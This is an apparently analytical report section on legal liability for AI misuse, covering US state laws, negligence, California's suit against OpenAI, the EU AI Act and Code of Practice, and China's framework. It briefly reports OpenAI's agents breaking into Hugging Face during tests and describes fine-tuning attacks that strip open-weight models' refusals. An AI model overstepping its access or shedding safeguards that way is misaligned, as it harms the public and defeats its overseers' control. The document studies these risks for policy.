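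The current laws' definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the 2025 espionage campaign, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so an equally supervised attack on hospitals' computers might fall outside the definition even if it killed patients. SB 1047 had no such gap for critical infrastructure, because it also covered a model that gave a person precise instructions for an attack.

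### Negligence and the attacker in between

All three laws leave other legal duties in place, so the victims' families could still sue the company for negligence. In its analysis of SB 1047, the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the general rule in the state's Civil Code that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Tamirisa and colleagues used the same idea to argue that a company whose model is easy to turn into a weapon could be liable.

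In a negligence case, the families would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it fell short of that duty, and that this failure caused the deaths. American judges sometimes assess the second point with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B < P × L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of that harm.

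Suppose, using invented numbers, that publishing the weights creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that does $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 million. Filtering the training data for $200,000 would halve the risk, avoiding $500,000 of expected harm, so it would be negligent not to filter. Keeping the weights private would avoid the full $1 million, but the formula would not require it if it deprived honest users of benefits worth $50 million. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 100, the expected harm would be $100 million, and the company should have kept the weights private. Nobody can currently measure that probability well enough to choose between these answers, so each side would bring experts with very different estimates.

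Causation would be harder to prove because, between the release and the deaths, a stranger chose to remove the guardrails and the group chose to build the weapon. Courts often treat a third person's crime as an intervening cause that relieves an earlier, careless party of liability, but usually not if the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a warehouse owner who leaves explosives unlocked can't easily avoid liability for harm done by a thief who steals them.

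Under the first RAISE Act, harm by an "intervening human actor" counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. New York has repealed the clause, but a court hearing a negligence case would probably have to consider much the same questions.

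The families would have a good argument on foreseeability. Developers publish frameworks about this danger, OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss to simulate it, and thousands of models with their guardrails removed are already available on Hugging Face. The families could also name precautions the company might have taken, such as filtering the training data, testing an altered copy or releasing the model in stages. The documents that state laws require developers to publish would help the families, because a company that skipped a test its competitors routinely run would have to explain why.

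The company could reply that foreseeing misuse in general is different from foreseeing a mass killing as a probable result of one release. It could add that no guardrail would have survived the stranger's changes, so the families are in effect asking a court to ban open weights, a decision that belongs to legislators. Its best defence may be the marginal-risk argument again: the group could have got the same help from another downloadable model, so the deaths might have happened without the release. The state laws don't count other models as an alternative source of information, but that would not help the families, because negligence law has its own rules on causation.

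The company's argument about guardrails is weaker than it seems. If a developer knows that its safeguards will not survive publication, it has reason to test what the model can do without them before deciding whether to publish. A developer can be asked to run that test without being banned from publishing. The causation problem is more serious, and it will get worse for victims as more models with similar abilities become available.

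Negligence law also applies only after harm has occurred, and a company couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic. When potential losses far exceed a company's assets, the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent them. This is one reason to have rules that apply before release.

Courts are beginning to hear related claims about smaller-scale harms. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a California lawsuit alleging that the chatbot worsened a stalker's delusions and helped with his violent planning. The plaintiff, named as Doe, claims negligence, defective design and failure to warn. Because the user allegedly threatened someone else, the case may test more directly than the better-known suits by state governments whether a developer is liable for harm a user does to others.

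Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, has ten counts, including two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The article describes product liability as the most consequential part. If a court treats a chatbot as a product, its maker can be liable for a defective design even if the maker was careful. It is still unclear how negligence or product liability would apply to weights that someone else has altered.

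### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of knowingly developing models without the necessary safeguards. The state's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Bonta calls the break-in one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer.

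California's suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the safety or rights of the public. This theory doesn't depend on a statute that lists required guardrails. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. Bonta described the duty as "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place." If a court accepts that principle, California would have something like the duty in SB 1047, even though the bill was vetoed.

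The case would still leave the question of misuse largely open. It concerns the conduct of OpenAI's agents during the company's own tests, when OpenAI controlled the models, the computers and the monitoring. No malicious user was involved, and nobody had downloaded the weights. Bonta rejects blaming the machines, but in a misuse case the defendant would blame a person, which is a much more familiar defence. A win for California would make it easier to argue that developers owe the public a duty to have safeguards, but it would not establish that they are responsible for what a stranger does with an altered copy.

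### Testing that could block a release

Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, the developer decided whether its model was safe to release, and the attorney general could challenge that decision in court. A stricter system would require independent testing before release and let the government block the release. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic asked for binding rules of this kind, provided that officials followed a transparent legal process when blocking a release. The June 2 executive order provides only for voluntary tests.

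The case for such a power is strongest for open weights, because nobody can withdraw them after release. A useful test would check a maliciously fine-tuned copy of the model, like the one OpenAI made of gpt-oss, against a fixed limit. Independent testing would also take the decision away from the company that wants to sell the model.

Critics of mandatory testing have several good points. The government's testing body may lack the staff to examine every leading model quickly, and delays deprive defenders and researchers of useful tools. Large companies can afford testing more easily than smaller rivals, so a proposal from Anthropic deserves some suspicion. Officials could also abuse the power or use it in a panic, as they arguably did with the export-control order against Fable 5.

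But that episode also supports Anthropic's request, because it showed that the government can already stop a release without an agreed test or a clear procedure. A law could specify what evidence justifies a block, set a deadline for the decision and let the developer appeal. The standard matters as much as the procedure, since no current model would pass a test that required unbreakable guardrails.

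A national rule would also have limited reach, because Americans could still download weights that a Chinese developer had published. The United States could restrict companies that host or sell access to such a model, but it could not remove every copy. Unless other countries adopted similar rules, blocking American releases would probably delay public access to comparable models by only months.

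### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override all of these state duties by passing a law, which lawyers call pre-emption. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In November 2025, members of Congress were considering a pre-emption provision for the annual defence bill, and 36 state attorneys general signed a letter against it, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) reports. The following month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

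Congress had not passed a comparable safety law by July 2026. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 that month, he told reporters that Congress and the president had been unwilling to act, the Daily Herald reports. As of early December, California's law remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are still scheduled to take effect.

The states have also provided for future federal rules. California and New York can let developers meet an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state one. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole law, but only if those rules also require independent audits. If a federal law overrode the state laws without replacing their requirements, the remaining constraints on developers would be their own pledges and any duty the courts find under negligence and public nuisance law. Congress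 could instead pre-empt state law with a single, stronger national standard, including a duty to have adequate guardrails, which California and New York both drafted and then abandoned.

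## European Union law: a duty to reduce systemic risk that reaches open-weight models

The European Union imposes the kind of duty that California and New York drafted and then abandoned. Since August 2, 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable models, including developers who publish their weights, to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The Act does not specify which guardrails are sufficient, but a voluntary code of practice supplies most of that detail. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duty.

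### Which models the duty covers

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it because its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes high-impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the American state laws. The Commission can also designate a small model that turns out to be dangerous, which the state laws would not cover.

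A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the model's total training compute before they start the main training run. The Commission can therefore learn about a powerful open-weight model well before anyone can download it.

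The developer can try to rebut the presumption with evidence that its model is not among the most advanced. It can't do so by pointing to its guardrails, because the Commission considers that a model with guardrails still poses risks that someone has to manage. Good guardrails do count towards meeting the duty to manage those risks.

The comparison with the most advanced models is a weak point in the law. The Commission treats "high impact" as a level that rises as models improve. A developer whose open-weight model matches the best closed model of five months earlier could argue that its model no longer qualifies, even though far more people can now misuse that level of ability. The developer would have to prove this, and the Commission could still designate the model. It could also set a lower threshold for open weights, since *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows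 thresholds to reflect how a developer releases a model.

### What the Act requires

Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, contains four duties. The developer must:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
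- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattack.

The second duty goes further than the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A company that faithfully follows a weak safety plan complies with those laws, but it could breach the Act, which requires it to mitigate the risk itself. But Article 55 doesn't define how much mitigation is enough, so developers are less certain about what they must do.

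Offering a model in the EU as a free download counts as putting it on the market, wherever the developer is based. Z.AI and Moonshot AI therefore have the same duties as a French company if their models qualify. According to the guidelines, a developer outside the EU can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution and use. A company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market takes on the duties instead. The exclusion doesn't stop people in Europe from downloading published weights.

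### What the Code of Practice adds

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapter on severe risks, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; help with large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and large-scale manipulation.

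For each of the four, the company defines risk tiers in advance. Each tier is a measurable level of danger, based mainly on what the model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The company also describes the guardrails each tier would require. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case it underestimated the model's abilities in testing or people get around the guardrails.

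The company may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the guardrails and repeat the assessment. These rules resemble the companies' own pledges, but unlike OpenAI's framework, the chapter makes no exception when a competitor is less careful.

The rules on testing come close to requiring what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Testers must be at least as good at bringing out a model's abilities as the attackers that worry the company, and the chapter lists fine-tuning among the methods. Qualified outside evaluators must normally take part. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, about four times the week that Thinking Machines planned between launching Inkling 2 Small and publishing its weights.

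Several provisions deal with open weights directly. Guardrails must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the chapter gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. The developer must take its release strategy into account, and the chapter suggests withholding the weights at first as one possible measure. The duty to protect the weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them. It also excludes models less capable than one people can already download, which applies marginal-risk reasoning to security.

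Signatories also accept fixed deadlines for reporting incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline after the company learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
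| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The EU rules make theft of a model's weights reportable even if nobody has been hurt, whereas the American state laws do so only if the theft results in death or injury.

The company must also send the AI Office a full report on the model by the day of release. It can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim version and the office considers it to be acting in good faith. This delay is reasonable for a closed model, because the Commission could still have it withdrawn. With open weights, officials might not read about a serious problem until after thousands of people have downloaded the model.

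### What is binding, and who has signed

| Text | Status | What happens if a developer departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Binding on every developer it covers | The Commission can impose fines |
| Code of Practice | Voluntary | A developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another adequate way |
| Commission guidelines | Not binding on developers | The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means |

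Signing the code makes compliance easier to demonstrate. In its invitation to sign, the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code.

By September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Thinking Machines and Z.AI were not listed, so several of the most important open-weight developers had not promised to follow that chapter.

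Mistral is a signatory, yet the *AI Safety Index* recorded in June that the company had published no safety framework. Both can be true, because a signatory with a qualifying model must give its framework to the AI Office but has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral may also have had no qualifying model. The public can't tell which explanation is right, which is a weakness of a system that relies so heavily on confidential documents.

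### The open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts some open-source models, but only from paperwork. Under *Article 53*, a developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the weights and basic information about the model's design and use, needn't prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If the developer is outside the EU, it also needn't appoint a representative there. All such developers must still meet the Act's duties on copyright and on summarising the training data.

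The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. It exists because publishing a model already makes it fairly transparent, so a small developer can reasonably skip some documents. But transparency doesn't make a dangerous model harder to misuse.

The Commission's guidelines interpret "free and open-source" strictly. A licence that allows only research, or requires large businesses to pay, doesn't qualify. Developers of smaller models can still take some precautions without losing the exemption. They can verify the identity of people who download the model, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, and can include proportionate licence terms against uses that seriously threaten public safety.

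### When someone who alters a model becomes responsible

In the example of the chemical attack under American law, a stranger removed an open-weight model's refusals and uploaded the altered copy. The EU guidelines would probably not make that stranger responsible for the model either. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider, the Act's term for the responsible developer, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original:

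*C_modification > C_original / 3*

Suppose a model has 200 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. These numbers are invented. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives:

| Training | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Modification at the one-third threshold | 6.7 trillion | 8 × 10²⁴ |
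| Fine-tuning on as much text as the longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* | 300 million | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |

The fine-tuning attack in the last row is about 22,000 times too small to meet the test. If the person can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines instead use a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is still roughly 9,000 times the compute used in the attack.

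The compute test fits badly with the principle it is meant to apply, because stripping out a model's refusals may greatly increase the systemic risk while using almost no compute. The test is only indicative, so the European Commission or a court could still treat someone who does this as the provider. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional cases.

The Commission has a sensible reason for setting a high threshold. It argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk, so whoever makes that modification should take over the duties. By the same reasoning, the original developer can foresee small changes, and removing refusals is the most predictable of them. The developer's risk assessment should therefore cover copies that strangers have altered with little compute. This places the duty on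 a company that regulators can find, but it requires that company to plan for changes made by people it can't control.

### Can the developer of an open-weight model comply?

No known guardrail inside a model reliably survives determined fine-tuning, and the code doesn't require one that does. If it did, no company could publish the weights of a model with systemic risk. The law aims to reduce the risk, and the chapter requires companies to test their guardrails more thoroughly the more their case for release depends on them. A developer can therefore comply by making a case that doesn't depend on refusals.

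The most convincing evidence is a low score after testers have removed the guardrails and trained the model to be as dangerous as they can make it. If that copy stays well below the relevant risk tier, it matters much less that outsiders can remove the refusals. OpenAI made this kind of case for gpt-oss. The company would have to repeat the assessment as attackers' methods improve, though it could no longer withdraw the weights if the result changed.

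Filtering dangerous text out of the training data can help a developer stay below the tier in biology, though it does little about hacking.

A staged release is more useful against hacking, provided that defenders finish fixing their systems before the weights become public. A fixed two-week delay, like Z.AI's for GLM-5.3, would be weak evidence that they had finished.

If the altered copy is still too dangerous after these measures, the developer should not publish the weights. It can still sell access through its own service, where filters and account monitoring count towards reducing the risk. Open-weight developers can therefore comply with the Act, but they may not be able to publish the weights of every model they would like to.

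EU lawmakers have addressed tampering more explicitly for a different harm. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to ban systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The law's preamble lists possible safeguards such as refusal training, filters and data cleaning. Under the preamble, safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them "without significant technical modification", and open-source release is a factor in judging how a developer should respond to a bypass.

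This is a clearer standard than the one for systemic risk, and fairer to developers of open-weight models, because it doesn't require a guardrail to stop somewho substantially alters the system. But it would be too lenient for biological weapons, where one skilled person could remove the guardrails and share the result with people who intend mass murder.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking these duties in the first year they applied. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website. A company with a turnover of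 €2 billion could be fined €60 million, whereas California's law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation.

It is debatable whether these powers apply to a model before its release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. But Article 55 expressly mentions risks from development, and the Commission considers that a model's life begins when its main training run starts. If the Act is read to exclude models before release, the Commission would have little power over a dangerous model until then, which is too late to prevent copying if the weights are open.

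The recall power has the same limitation, because an order to stop distributing a model can't remove copies from private computers. A fine also does little to deter a foreign developer with hardly any business in Europe.

### Too strict or too loose?

Meta objected to the code as a whole and refused to sign it. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports the company's complaint that the rules hold back new products and that Europe is taking the wrong approach. Meta is still bound by the Act, so refusing to sign mainly means it must find its own way to show compliance.

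A stronger objection from supporters of open weights is that the compute threshold may soon cover far more models than the rules were meant for. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter share this concern. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies but cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Many of those models would be much less capable than the best ones, and a university or start-up might not be able to afford the testing.

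The Commission can raise the compute threshold. Developers can contest the presumption, but their duties continue while they wait for an answer. The drafters want a faster procedure and a test based on capabilities. Such a test would be better than just raising the threshold, because a model trained with less compute can still help someone make a weapon.

Critics who want stricter rules can point out that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges this but replies that a company has to set its limits in advance, so it can't relax them just before a launch. This is better than deciding case by case, but a company can still revise its framework between models if it records the reasons and informs the AI Office. The protection therefore depends on officials being willing to challenge a limit that is too generous.

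The Commission may not have enough staff to enforce these rules. In July 2025, the drafters called for 100 people in its AI safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole, along with higher pay and faster recruitment. Their model was Britain's AI Security Institute, which had hired leading experts even though it had no rules to enforce.

For open-weight models, the most useful change would be for officials to receive the full safety report several weeks before the weights are published. They could then object before the weights are out, though this wouldn't amount to a licence because the developer would still make the decision. Developers would lose some speed and might worry about leaks, but these drawbacks seem small given that they can't reverse the release.

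### China's approach to open-source responsibility

Chinese standards emphasize shared responsibility more than EU law does. The standards committee TC260 published version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, TC260 recommends that open-source developers and communities cooperate more closely on disclosing risks, defining prohibited uses and clarifying each party's security obligations. This could involve hosting sites and people who modify models, whom the EU's duty mostly leaves out. But TC260 only recommends this cooperation, whereas the Commission can fine the particular company that bears the EU's duty.

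China also has binding rules on generative AI services, which date from 2023 and apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus on controlling content and protecting intellectual property and users' rights, and address the dangers specific to advanced models less.
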